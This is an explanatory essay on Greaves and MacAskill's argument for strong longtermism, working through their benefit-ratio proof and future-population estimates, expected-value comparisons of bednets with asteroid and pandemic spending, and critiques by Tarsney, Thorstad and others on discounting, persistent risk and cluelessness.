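# Strong longtermism: Greaves and MacAskill's argument that far-future effects matter most

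## The thesis and the comparison of benefits behind it

Strong longtermism holds that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. The standard defence is *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), a working paper by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Their argument starts from the size of the future. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years, while the Earth may stay habitable for humans for another billion years. So many people could live in that time that even a slight improvement in their prospects might outweigh anything the same effort could do for people alive now, though whether it would is largely a question of arithmetic.

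The idea is older than the paper. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that under total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, we should maximise the chance that humanity settles space. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead started from broader assumptions and reached the similar conclusion that what matters most is the general path our descendants take over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. Greaves and MacAskill built the first version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, in 2019, around an imaginary philanthropist, Shivani, who wants to spend $10,000 in the way that most improves the world. The 2021 rewrite keeps Shivani but focuses on a whole society's spending, and it narrows the thesis from "a wide class" of decisions to the most important ones. The paper is now the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025),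 edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Another chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* by Greaves and Tarsney, quotes the central sentence from a 2023 text of the paper, and the wording is the same as in 2021.

Longtermism is a weaker view than strong longtermism. Greaves and colleagues define it, roughly, as the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". Someone can accept that and still give reducing global poverty equal priority. But usage varies, and Greaves and Tarsney use "longtermism" to mean the strong thesis.

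### What the thesis claims

Strong longtermism has an axiological version, about value, and a deontic version, about duty. In *The Case for Longtermism*, a talk on the same argument, Greaves separates the axiological question of which actions have the best expected consequences from the deontic question of which actions are most worth choosing once we have weighed every other moral consideration. The calculations below concern the axiological version, and the deontic version needs a further argument.

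Axiological strong longtermism (ASL) has two clauses. In the most important decisions facing people today:

- (i) every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future;
- (ii) every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

If clause (i) holds, one can find the good options by looking at far-future effects first. Clause (ii) is about where the value of those options comes from. If bednets against malaria were the best option for both the near and the far future and did equal good in each, clause (i) could be true, but clause (ii) would be false because the far future would not be the main source of their value.

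The "far future" means everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years after the decision, and the near future is the time before it. A benefit is an improvement on a status quo in which the money or time goes to waste. Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits by *ex ante* value, which is how good an option is given what we know when we choose. An asteroid search that finds nothing may still have been an excellent choice. For most of the paper they equate ex ante value with expected value, the average of an option's possible values weighted by their probabilities. A 1% chance of saving a thousand lives is then worth as much as saving ten lives for certain.

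The argument covers how a society or an individual spends money that is not restricted to a particular cause, and how an individual chooses a career. Greaves and MacAskill think far-future effects might also dominate in decisions such as whether to have a child, or in policy within one narrow field, but they consider this far from obvious. Greaves and Tarsney devote their chapter to the gap between the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish and a more expansive kind. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

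The choice of decisions is slightly circular. Greaves and MacAskill count these decisions among the most important partly because they offer a chance to influence the far future, so it is unsurprising if far-future effects dominate in them. The thesis still has substance because the decisions are ordinary. Many people give to charity or choose a career, and few of them consider the far future when they do.

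The thesis is also purely comparative. It implies that the available far-future benefits are many times larger than near-future ones, not that near-future benefits are small. Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 wording was less guarded. They wrote that in evaluating actions we can often ignore effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years "in the first instance", with short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers". The critical blog post *against longtermism* took this as advice simply to ignore consequences on that timescale. The 2021 text omits the remark about tie-breakers.

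### From a ratio of benefits to the thesis

In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill used averages to argue from a large future to the thesis. They supposed that civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, which makes its expected duration at least ten million years, or 100,000 centuries. An action is then better overall if it improves each of those centuries, on average, by slightly more than 1/100,000 of what the best short-run action achieves in the coming century. They call this threshold "a very low bar".

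The 2021 version instead compares totals, using a condition called *benefit ratio* (BR): the best far-future benefits attainable without net near-future harm are many times the best near-future benefits. For example, if the best available near-future benefit is 1 unit, and some option delivers 10 units in the far future without net near-future harm, then the best option overall is worth at least 10 units. Any option within 10% of the best is therefore worth at least 9. At most 1 of those 9 units can come from the near future, so at least 8 must come from the far future.

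The general proof, in the paper's appendix, uses the same reasoning. Let N(x) and F(x) be the near-future and far-future benefits of an option x, and let V(x) = N(x) + F(x) be its overall benefit. Let N\* and V\* be the highest near-future and overall benefits available, and F′ the highest far-future benefit available without net near-future harm. BR with factor n is the condition F′ ≥ nN\*.

1. Some option delivers F′ and does no net harm in the near future, so V\* ≥ F′.
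2. Take any option x within a fraction e of the best. Then V(x) ≥ (1 − e)V\* ≥ (1 − e)F′.
3. Subtract the near-future part, which is at most N\*. This gives F(x) ≥ (1 − e)F′ − N\*.
4. By BR, F′ is at least nN\*, so F(x) ≥ ((1 − e)n − 1)N\*. Since N\* ≥ N(x), the far-future benefits of x are at least (1 − e)n − 1 times its near-future ones.

The last step holds only if (1 − e)n is at least 1. With e = 0.1, the multiple is 8 when n = 10 and 899 when n = 1,000, but only 1.7 when n = 3, which few would call "much larger".

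Clause (i) needs a restriction, because the best option overall can be far from the best for the far future. Suppose option A is worth 100 in the far future and nothing in the near future, while option B is worth 200 in the far future but does 150 of near-future harm. A is better overall, by 100 to 50, yet it delivers only half of B's far-future benefit. Greaves and MacAskill therefore remove every option that does net near-future harm. F′ is then the highest far-future benefit of any remaining option, and a near-best option achieves at least 1 − e − 1/n of it, or 80% with n = 10 and e = 0.1. They regard the restriction as innocuous. That seems fair for the spending they have in mind, since searching the sky for asteroids harms nobody, at least compared with wasting the money.

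The proof is elementary, so the only dispute is over how large n is. Showing that n is large requires an upper limit on near-future good and a lower limit on the far-future good that money can buy.

### How many future beings to expect

The far-future side of the comparison depends on how many beings there will be. Greaves and MacAskill collect several benchmarks for how long humanity might last. If humanity faced only natural extinction risks, its expected lifespan would be 87,000 years or more. Mammalian species last between 0.5 and 6 million years on average, mass extinctions come every 30 to 100 million years, and the Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years. The United Nations projects that the population will plateau at about 11 billion by 2100. In a 2021 technical report, Toby Newberry combined such figures into six scenarios, half of which include digital life, meaning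 conscious beings that run on computers.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lifespan of a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

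Expected value depends on the average over such scenarios, weighted by credence, and the largest scenario to which a person gives any real credence contributes far more than the rest. A credence of 0.01% in the biological Milky Way scenario by itself adds 10^32 lives to the average. Pessimism changes the average far less. A 50% credence that there will be no future beings only halves it.

Greaves and MacAskill settle on three estimates of the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate is 10^24, and they think any reasonable person's estimate should be higher. A credence of one in a thousand in the biological Solar System scenario is enough to reach that figure, and one in a billion is enough to reach their low estimate of 10^18. Their restricted estimate, 10^14, comes from the first row of the table, with zero credence in anything larger. The 2019 paper's figure of 10^15 came from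 a simpler calculation, which assumed a 1% chance of ten billion people per century for a billion years. Lowering that chance to 0.1% also gives 10^14.

The restricted estimate requires a lot of confidence, even though it sounds cautious. The average stays near 10^14 only if one's credence in the biological Solar System scenario is below about one in ten trillion. On the other hand, it is odd to base a budget on an average that depends on scenarios most people would dismiss. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with that worry, which is why they include the smaller estimates.

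### Bednets, asteroids and pandemics

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for near-future benefits. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that bednets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. A GiveWell estimate from 2021 is nearer $5,000, which lowers the benchmark to 0.02. Greaves and MacAskill do not claim to have proved that bednets do the most good in the short run. Some more speculative project might do more, and they set aside work on factory farming to avoid comparing benefits across species. They also leave out any effects bednets have on the far future.

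The chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across will hit the Earth in the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million, now that astronomers have tracked most of the large ones. Finding the rest would cost at most $1.2 billion.

- If such an asteroid hits, the assumed chance of human extinction is 1%. The risk of extinction by this route is therefore 1 in 15 billion.
- If astronomers see it coming, deflection and preparation cut that risk by an assumed 5%. The full search therefore lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 300 billion, or 3.3 × 10^−12.
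- $1.2 billion is 12 million lots of $100, so each $100 buys a reduction of about 2.8 × 10^−19.
- Multiplied by 10^24 future beings, that is about 300,000 lives. With 10^18 it is 0.3 lives, and with 10^14 it is 0.00003.

Greaves and MacAskill make a similar calculation for pandemics. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century by at least 1% in relative terms. Their three estimates of that risk range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill reject the method behind the highest estimate as flawed and use the geometric mean of the other two, about 1 in 22,000. On these figures, each $100 spent lowers the chance of extinction by 1.8 × 10^−16.

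| Lives per $100 | Main (10^24) | Low (10^18) | Restricted (10^14) | Future beings needed to equal bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid search up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Completing the asteroid search | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | – |

The first row is NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which cost $71 million by 2012. It would have been more cost-effective than bednets even on the restricted estimate, but that money is spent, and the next dollar spent on asteroids does about 1,800 times less good. Readers with a different view of the future can use the last column. BR requires "many times" the near-future benefit, not just an equal benefit, so a reader who takes that to mean ten times would multiply each figure in that column by ten.

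On the main estimate, pandemic preparedness and the asteroid search both beat bednets by a wide margin. On the low estimate, pandemic preparedness is still about 7,000 times as good as bednets, but the asteroid search is only 11 times as good, so a near-future project ten times as good as bednets would nearly match it. On the restricted estimate, both do less good than bednets, and the case rests entirely on a separate calculation for risks from artificial intelligence, whose inputs are much less certain.

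The inputs are also uncertain. The bednet figure is based on trials, but the 1% and the 5% in the asteroid calculation are assumptions, if modest ones. Using 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 22,000 in the pandemic calculation raises the restricted result from 0.02 lives to 8, and using 1 in 600,000 lowers it to 0.0007. Greaves and MacAskill name the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points of their case. Every row also depends on the assumption that if humanity survives this century, it will go on to have the long future in question, which makes survival what they call a persistent state.

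The figures are for spending by society as a whole, but they also apply to individuals. Greaves and MacAskill expect diminishing returns, so an individual's $10,000 should buy at least a proportional share of the risk reduction.

### Which assumptions matter

The calculations assume total utilitarianism, which counts an extra future life as much as a life saved today, and risk neutrality, which counts a one-in-a-million chance of a million lives as much as one life. Greaves and MacAskill say that neither assumption is essential. They argue that risk aversion favours their conclusion, because the projects in question guard against catastrophe. Without total utilitarianism, the calculations about extinction may fail, so Greaves and MacAskill rely instead on the risks from artificial intelligence, where a large population exists either way. They are less sure that the argument works without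 the standard treatment of very small probabilities.

Greaves and MacAskill, however, call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential" to their argument. Pure time preference means giving well-being less weight merely because it comes later. It differs from the ordinary discounting of money, which reflects interest and the expectation that people will grow richer.

If well-being is discounted at 1% a year, well-being a century from now counts for about 37% of the same well-being today. With a constant population for ever, the first 100 years are then worth 63 undiscounted years, and all later years together are worth 37. (In the 2019 version, Greaves and MacAskill put the later years at about a third of the first century. That is roughly their share of the total, but they are worth 58% of the first century.) At ten billion lives per century, those 37 years amount to 3.7 billion lives.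 If that figure replaces 10^14 or 10^24 as the number of future lives, $100 of pandemic preparedness buys less than a millionth of a far-future life.

With discounting, space settlement adds little to the total. If all 10^45 lives in the largest scenario took place ten thousand years from now, a discount rate of 1% a year would give them the combined weight of a few dozen people today. Even at 0.1% a year, with a constant population, the pandemic figure is about 1,500 times smaller than the figure for bednets.

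The argument therefore depends heavily on a zero rate of pure time preference. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state the underlying principle in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*: the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. Moral philosophers almost universally agree, but economists are more divided than the paper's phrase "reasonably widespread" suggests. In the survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of the experts favoured a rate at or very near zero. According to the 2019 version of their paper, the median among the others was 1%, which is high enough to defeat the argument.

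Caring more about one's contemporaries is less of a threat to the thesis, as long as the extra weight does not compound every year. If someone alive today matters ten times as much as anyone in the far future, each far-future figure is divided by ten just once. The asteroid search then only matches bednets on the low estimate, but pandemic preparedness still beats them by a factor of 700.

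## Whether effects on the far future wash out

The extinction calculations multiply a small change in this century's risk by the number of lives that might follow. That step fails if the expected effects of an action fade with time, a possibility that Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis. If effects fade fast enough, the size of the future hardly matters. For example, if an action's expected benefit halves every century, the benefits in all later centuries add up to no more than the benefit in the first, whether civilisation lasts a thousand years or a billion.

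There are good reasons to suspect such fading. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore thought that no rational person would rely on a forecast beyond a few centuries. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), adds that the accuracy of expert political forecasts declines towards chance within about five years, though it stays above it. He knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead.

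The washing-out hypothesis is about expected (ex ante) effects. Actual (ex post) effects need not fade. Delaying a stranger for a minute can change which child they later conceive and, through that child's descendants, who is alive in a thousand years. But we have no idea whether those people will make the world better or worse, so the expected difference may be close to zero. Greaves and MacAskill reject the ex post version of the hypothesis. They accept that the ex ante version is true of some decisions, but deny that it is true of how a society spends its money.

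### Persistent states

Their answer is that some conditions of the world, once entered, last extremely long. The expected effects of an action will not fade quickly if:

- there are two or more such persistent states, and they differ greatly in value;
- the world has not yet entered any of them, but may do so in the foreseeable future;
- something we do now changes the odds of ending up in a better one.

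It is easy to have an effect that merely lasts. Tarsney points out that someone could bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly sure it would still be there in a million years, but that would do nobody any good.

Extinction is the main example, and it is persistent because the chance that humanity would evolve again is minuscule. Greaves and MacAskill also count a lasting takeover by AI or by a dictator who uses it. Extinction fits the second condition only loosely, since the world is already in the other state, human survival. Survival is also less clearly persistent. If humanity gets through this century but dies out in the next, most of the benefit is lost.

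Another civilisation might also fill our part of the universe if humans went extinct. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survived. If Earth produced no successor, it puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle the region at around 50%. If these replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. On the low estimate of future beings, that reduces the benefit of pandemic preparedness from 200 lives per $100 to 50, which is still 2,000 times the benefit of bednets.

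Forethought's essay is mainly an argument against the view that only extinction has lasting effects. Past societies kept changing partly because rulers died, could not fix their successors' values and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Forethought argues that advanced technology could remove those limits. It expects this century's events to settle about a third of the uncertainty over how valuable the future will be, mostly through developments other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure is a judgement, but the argument about technology is a serious reply to anyone who argues from history that nothing lasts.

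Greaves and MacAskill also argue that even if no project available today does more good than distributing bednets, society could still pay for research to find one that would. This would help only if later governments or donors acted on the results. Society could also save the money in a fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity appears. To reject this argument, a critic must hold both that nothing we can do now has much effect on the far future and that we will almost certainly never find anything that does.

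Research helps only if good options exist that we cannot yet identify. Tarsney finds it hard to believe that even a fully informed person could change nothing that lasts, because someone who knew the chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it.

### How fast effects would have to fade

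Tarsney quantified the objection by comparing two ways a donor could spend $1 million. Spending it on global health would gain 10,000 healthy life-years, which is 333 lives saved at $3,000 each, with 30 years per life. The alternative is to spend it on reducing existential risk, which here means the risk that civilisation dies out.

The benefit of the second option lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. A later catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save. Or, if humanity has died out, another civilisation may evolve or arrive and fill the gap. After either event, the world is in the same condition as it would have been without the donation. The expected value of the donation, in healthy life-years, is

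p × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T.

- **p** is the increase in the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years, when t = 0. Tarsney assumes that all of humanity's working time over that period, about 10^16 hours, could raise the chance by 1 percentage point. $1 million buys 20,000 hours, so p = 2 × 10^−14.
- **E** is the value of civilisation on Earth, 6 billion healthy life-years a year.
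- **S × n(t)** is the value of space settlement. Each settled star adds S = 300 million life-years a year, and n(t) is the number of stars that humanity has reached by time t, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light.
- **e^(−rt)** is the chance that no nullifying event has happened by time t, if such events occur at a yearly rate r.
- **T** is the latest date at which life is possible: 10^14 years with settlement, 500 million years without.

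The last factor but one works like a discount rate, although it comes from uncertainty and involves no preference for earlier well-being.

If humanity stays on Earth, the integral is close to E/r unless r is extremely small. Since p × E is 0.00012 life-years a year, the donation reaches 10,000 life-years only when r is below about 0.000000012, or 1 in 83 million a year. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could by itself exceed that rate. But his inputs are deliberately cautious. If p is 10^−10 and the Solar System supports 100 times as much value as today, the threshold rises to about 0.006 a year.

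If humanity settles space, the number of stars settled grows with the cube of time, and the integral of t^3 × e^(−rt) is 6/r^4. Halving r therefore multiplies the value by about 16 while settlement remains within the Milky Way. The donation does more good than one to global health if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3% a century.

Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic figures imply a p about 90 times larger than Tarsney's. If humanity stays on Earth, the threshold also rises 90-fold, to about one in a million a year. If humanity settles space, the threshold rises only by a factor of about 3, the fourth root of 90, to about four in 10,000 a year.

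| Yearly rate r | Value with settlement (global health = 1) | Value on Earth only (global health = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10^−3 | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 10^−4 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10^−5 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 10^−6 | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 10^−8 | 450 billion | 1.2 |

Nobody knows r, and the uncertainty changes the answer. Suppose someone expects space settlement, is 99% sure that r is 10^−3 and gives 1% credence to 10^−6. Their expected value has to be calculated by averaging the values at each rate, not the rates themselves. The 99% contributes about 0.0003 and the 1% contributes 470,000, so the most favourable scenario supplies nearly all of the total, as it does with the estimates of future lives. Averaging the two rates first would give a rate of about 0.00099, at which global health would easily be the better option.

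The same reasoning does not work for the Earth-only case with the cautious inputs. Even if nothing ever nullified the benefit, the donation would be worth only six times as much as a donation to global health, so a 1% credence in that possibility adds only 0.06 times the value of the global health donation.

Tarsney assigns a one-in-a-thousand credence to space settlement and, given settlement, a one-in-a-thousand credence to r being at most 10^−6. These credences are enough to make the donation 47 times as good as giving to global health. Adding small credences in faster travel and in stars that power vast numbers of simulated minds raises the figure to 160 billion, though the probability that all these assumptions hold is only 10^−14. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the faster travel and the simulated minds might deserve a probability as small as 10^−1000. Tarsney calls this overconfident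 but admits that such judgements are partly subjective.

He concludes that the case for longtermism holds for anyone willing to maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it holds only because of minuscule probabilities. He also suspects that the relevant future is shorter than longtermists usually assume. At a rate of 10^−5, 99% of the donation's value arrives within about a million years.

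### When every century is dangerous

Many people who worry about extinction think the risk is far above these thresholds. Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If a risk of 20% a century continued indefinitely, Tarsney's donation would be worth less than a ten-thousandth as much as the global health option.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord to show why. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same extinction risk R.

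1. Let W be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − R, gains v, and then faces the same prospects again. So W = (1 − R)(v + W).
2. Surviving the century is therefore worth v + W, which works out at v/R.
3. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × R.
4. The gain is f × R × v/R = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out. Removing all of this century's risk is worth just one extra century, however long the Earth stays habitable.

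Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% a century and each century that humanity survives contains 10^10 lives. Surviving this century then adds 5 × 10^10 expected future lives. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, gains 0.02 × 5 × 10^10 = 10^9 lives. If we instead assume 10^14 future lives, the same cut gains 2 × 10^12, which is 2,000 times as much. The results differ because they assume different futures. Someone who expects a 20% risk in every century should expect about four more centuries, so they cannot also expect 10^14 more people.

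Saving a billion lives with bednets, at $4,000 a life, would cost $4 trillion, so a programme that removed a tenth of the risk for less than that would still be more cost-effective than bednets. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v, where v is the value of this century, if the value of a century grows in proportion to time. It is worth 4.5v if value grows with the square of time, and about 60v if it grows with the cube, as in a simple model of space settlement. With cubic growth and a 0.2% risk per century, the same proportional cut is worth 75 million v. An astronomical payoff is still hard to get when risk is high, because humanity will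 probably die out before most of the growth happens.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to published estimates. One mistake he finds is confusing cumulative risk with risk per century. Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^16 future lives by a seemingly tiny reduction in extinction risk, 10^−8, and got 10^8 lives. But for humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century must average less than about two in a million over ten million centuries. People today can influence the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they can hardly influence it in the rest.

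Estimates for a single danger can also ignore background risk, the risk from everything else. One of the pandemic estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie implies a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year saved. Thorstad calculates that a background risk of 20% a century raises this to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also lowers pandemic risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. Greaves and MacAskill already counted only this century's reduction, so only the adjustment for background risk affects their figures. Their pandemic spending needs 1.4 × 10^14 future lives to be as cost-effective as bednets, which at 10^10 lives a century requires a constant total risk below about 1 in 14,000 a century.

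Thorstad's third correction is that the number of people a planet could support is a poor guide to how many there will be. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. But their projection extends present trends over many centuries, and a 1% credence in ten billion people per century for a million years brings the expected number back to 10^12. Thorstad also assumes slower space settlement, allowing each new colony a thousand years to mature before its people move on. This lowers Tarsney's threshold from 0.000135 to 0.0000145 a year.

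### Whether the danger will pass

The constant-risk result depends on risk staying constant. Carl Sagan thought that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", after which those that survive are much safer. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, including this one, and the risk then drops permanently to a lower level L. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − R)^N] + f × R × (1 − R)^(N−1) × v(1 − L)/L.

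The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and never exceeds v. The second is the gain from reaching safety, and it can be enormous. With R = 20% and f = 10%, Thorstad's figures are:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If each century contains 10^10 lives, 160v is 1.6 × 10^12 lives, close to the answer from simple multiplication. This result requires both a short period of danger and very low risk afterwards. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive to the end of it.

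Thorstad doubts that we should expect either. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how that would cut risk a thousandfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model gives a more precise reason for optimism. In it, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the dangers that most worry people come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend optimally on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could direct them towards it.

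Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. Colonies within the Solar System would offer much less protection against an engineered pandemic, and more distant colonies are many centuries off. Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period. The period might also end if society one day discovers nearly everything it can, a possibility raised in Forethought's essay. If new technology is the main source of risk, having little left to discover would remove a large part of that risk.

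These doubts leave the hypothesis unproven, but its defenders need only give it some probability. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, argues that the value of a very large future is cancelled out only if one thinks it almost impossible that extinction risk will ever fall to nearly zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of lasting a billion years.

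The table shows that even a modest credence in a safer future greatly raises the value of reducing risk now. Suppose someone gives 99% credence to a permanent risk of 20% a century and 1% to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% a century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7v. That is 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay constant, though still only about a hundredth of what it would be worth if safety were certain to follow. If the later risk is one in a million, the same reduction is worth about 160v. Thorstad's criticism therefore greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction for someone who is nearly certain that the danger will last, but reduces it much less for anyone who is unsure.

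## Cluelessness and tiny probabilities

Even if the future is vast and some effects last, expected value may be a poor guide to action. We may have no adequate basis for the probabilities needed to calculate it (the problem of cluelessness). Maximising expected value can also mean choosing a tiny chance of an enormous payoff over a large and certain benefit (the problem of fanaticism). Greaves and MacAskill name both problems among the weakest points in their case.

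### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that the unforeseeable consequences of our actions far outweigh the foreseeable ones, so we cannot base decisions on the overall good. Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that this uncertainty is usually harmless. For example, we have no more reason to think that going to the shops will lead to a future tyrant than that staying at home will. Greaves used the term "simple cluelessness" for such cases, where the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expected value.

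In complex cluelessness, we have reasons on both sides but no clear way to weigh them. Research on AI safety might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI more useful and so speed up the development of dangerous systems. We have no reason to treat these effects as symmetrical. Complex cluelessness also differs from an exact tie in expected value, which one extra life saved by either option would break. When we cannot weigh the evidence, an extra life still leaves us unable to say which option is better.

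Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI safety research, unlike a shopping trip, has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. This answers Lenman's objection but is less effective against complex cluelessness, because a critic can say that we do not know whether success or backfiring is more likely without saying that they are equally likely.

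### Arbitrary and imprecise probabilities

There is no evidence about AI risk comparable to the bednet trials, so a critic could say that the argument for ASL only reports its authors' guesses. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this, but they argue that some guesses are unreasonable even if nobody can refute them. As an example, they describe beliefs on which spending on AI safety would do less good than bednets:

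- there will be 10^14 future people;
- the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%;
- $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by 0.001% of its size.

The spending then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10^−5 × 10^−5 = 10^−10, which saves 10,000 lives in expectation. That is 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. Bednets save more only if all three figures are low. In expectation, $100 saves 10 lives with 10^18 future people and the same risk figures, or 100 lives with 10^14 people and Greaves and MacAskill's own risk figures. They consider it unreasonable to combine all three low figures but acknowledge that others disagree.

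Some philosophers think that with so little evidence we should use a set of probability functions, called a representor, that includes every reasonable one, rather than a single probability for each outcome. One option is then determinately better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. If one function gives 0.001 lives per $100 for AI safety and another gives 100 lives, neither AI safety nor bednets is determinately better, and ASL is not determinately true. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set includes a function that gives 0.001, but they are less sure of this than they are that nobody should use 0.001 as their only estimate.

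The possibility of backfiring is a bigger problem. Suppose $1 billion might either cut the risk of catastrophe by 1% of its size or raise it by 1%. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.1% for the risk itself, the results are:

| Chance of cutting / raising the risk | Lives per $100 with 10^14 future people | With 10^18 | With 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 20 | 200,000 | 200 billion |
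| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% / 60% | −20 | −200,000 | −200 billion |

Assuming more future people restores the argument in the 0.001 case but not here, because it increases the harm as much as the benefit. Someone who considers both the top and bottom rows reasonable cannot rank AI safety against bednets, however many future people they expect.

Such a person still has to choose. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every function in the set, so here both are permissible. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* defends this rule as plausible under deep uncertainty and argues that it conflicts with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. The problem extends to bednets, because the children they save will affect population, economic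 growth and politics for generations, and the bednet benchmark leaves these effects out. If we cannot weigh them, we cannot say that bednets are better overall than a charity that saves far fewer lives. Complex cluelessness therefore weakens the case for ASL without giving us a reason to favour the near future.

### Ambiguity aversion

Many people prefer bets with known odds, a preference called ambiguity aversion. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. People often prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to pick. The odds that bednets will do good are better known than the odds for AI safety work, so ambiguity aversion might seem to favour bednets.

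Greaves and MacAskill reply that altruists should care about ambiguity in how the world turns out, not in the difference they personally make. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you will win $100 if a ball drawn from it is red. If you add a $100 bet on black on the same draw, you are certain to win $100. The new bet is ambiguous by itself, but it removes all ambiguity from your winnings.

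Reducing extinction risk could work in a similar way. Published estimates of the risk range from about 1% to 50%. A project sure to remove a tenth of the risk would narrow that range to 0.9–45%, while one that might backfire could widen it. Greaves and MacAskill also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, a common view, though some philosophers defend ambiguity aversion.

### Considerations nobody has thought of

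Longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. The enormous benefits of science would probably not have occurred to them. Greaves and MacAskill use this example to raise the worry that we are just as unaware of what matters most. They give three replies:

- Overlooking a detail is like lacking any other information. It can lead to a worse choice without making the choice irrational at the time.
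- We can add a catch-all to our list of possibilities, to cover everything we have not thought of.
- The argument needs only a lower limit on how much good we can do for the far future, so it does not matter if the best options have not occurred to us.

The difficulty is deciding what value to give the catch-all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we have thought of everything important, in which case spending $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. The catch-all covers the other 10%. If the spending would raise the risk by more than about 1 in 11,000 in those unforeseen circumstances, it does more harm than good overall. It is hard to see what evidence could rule out a harm that large, or an equally large benefit.

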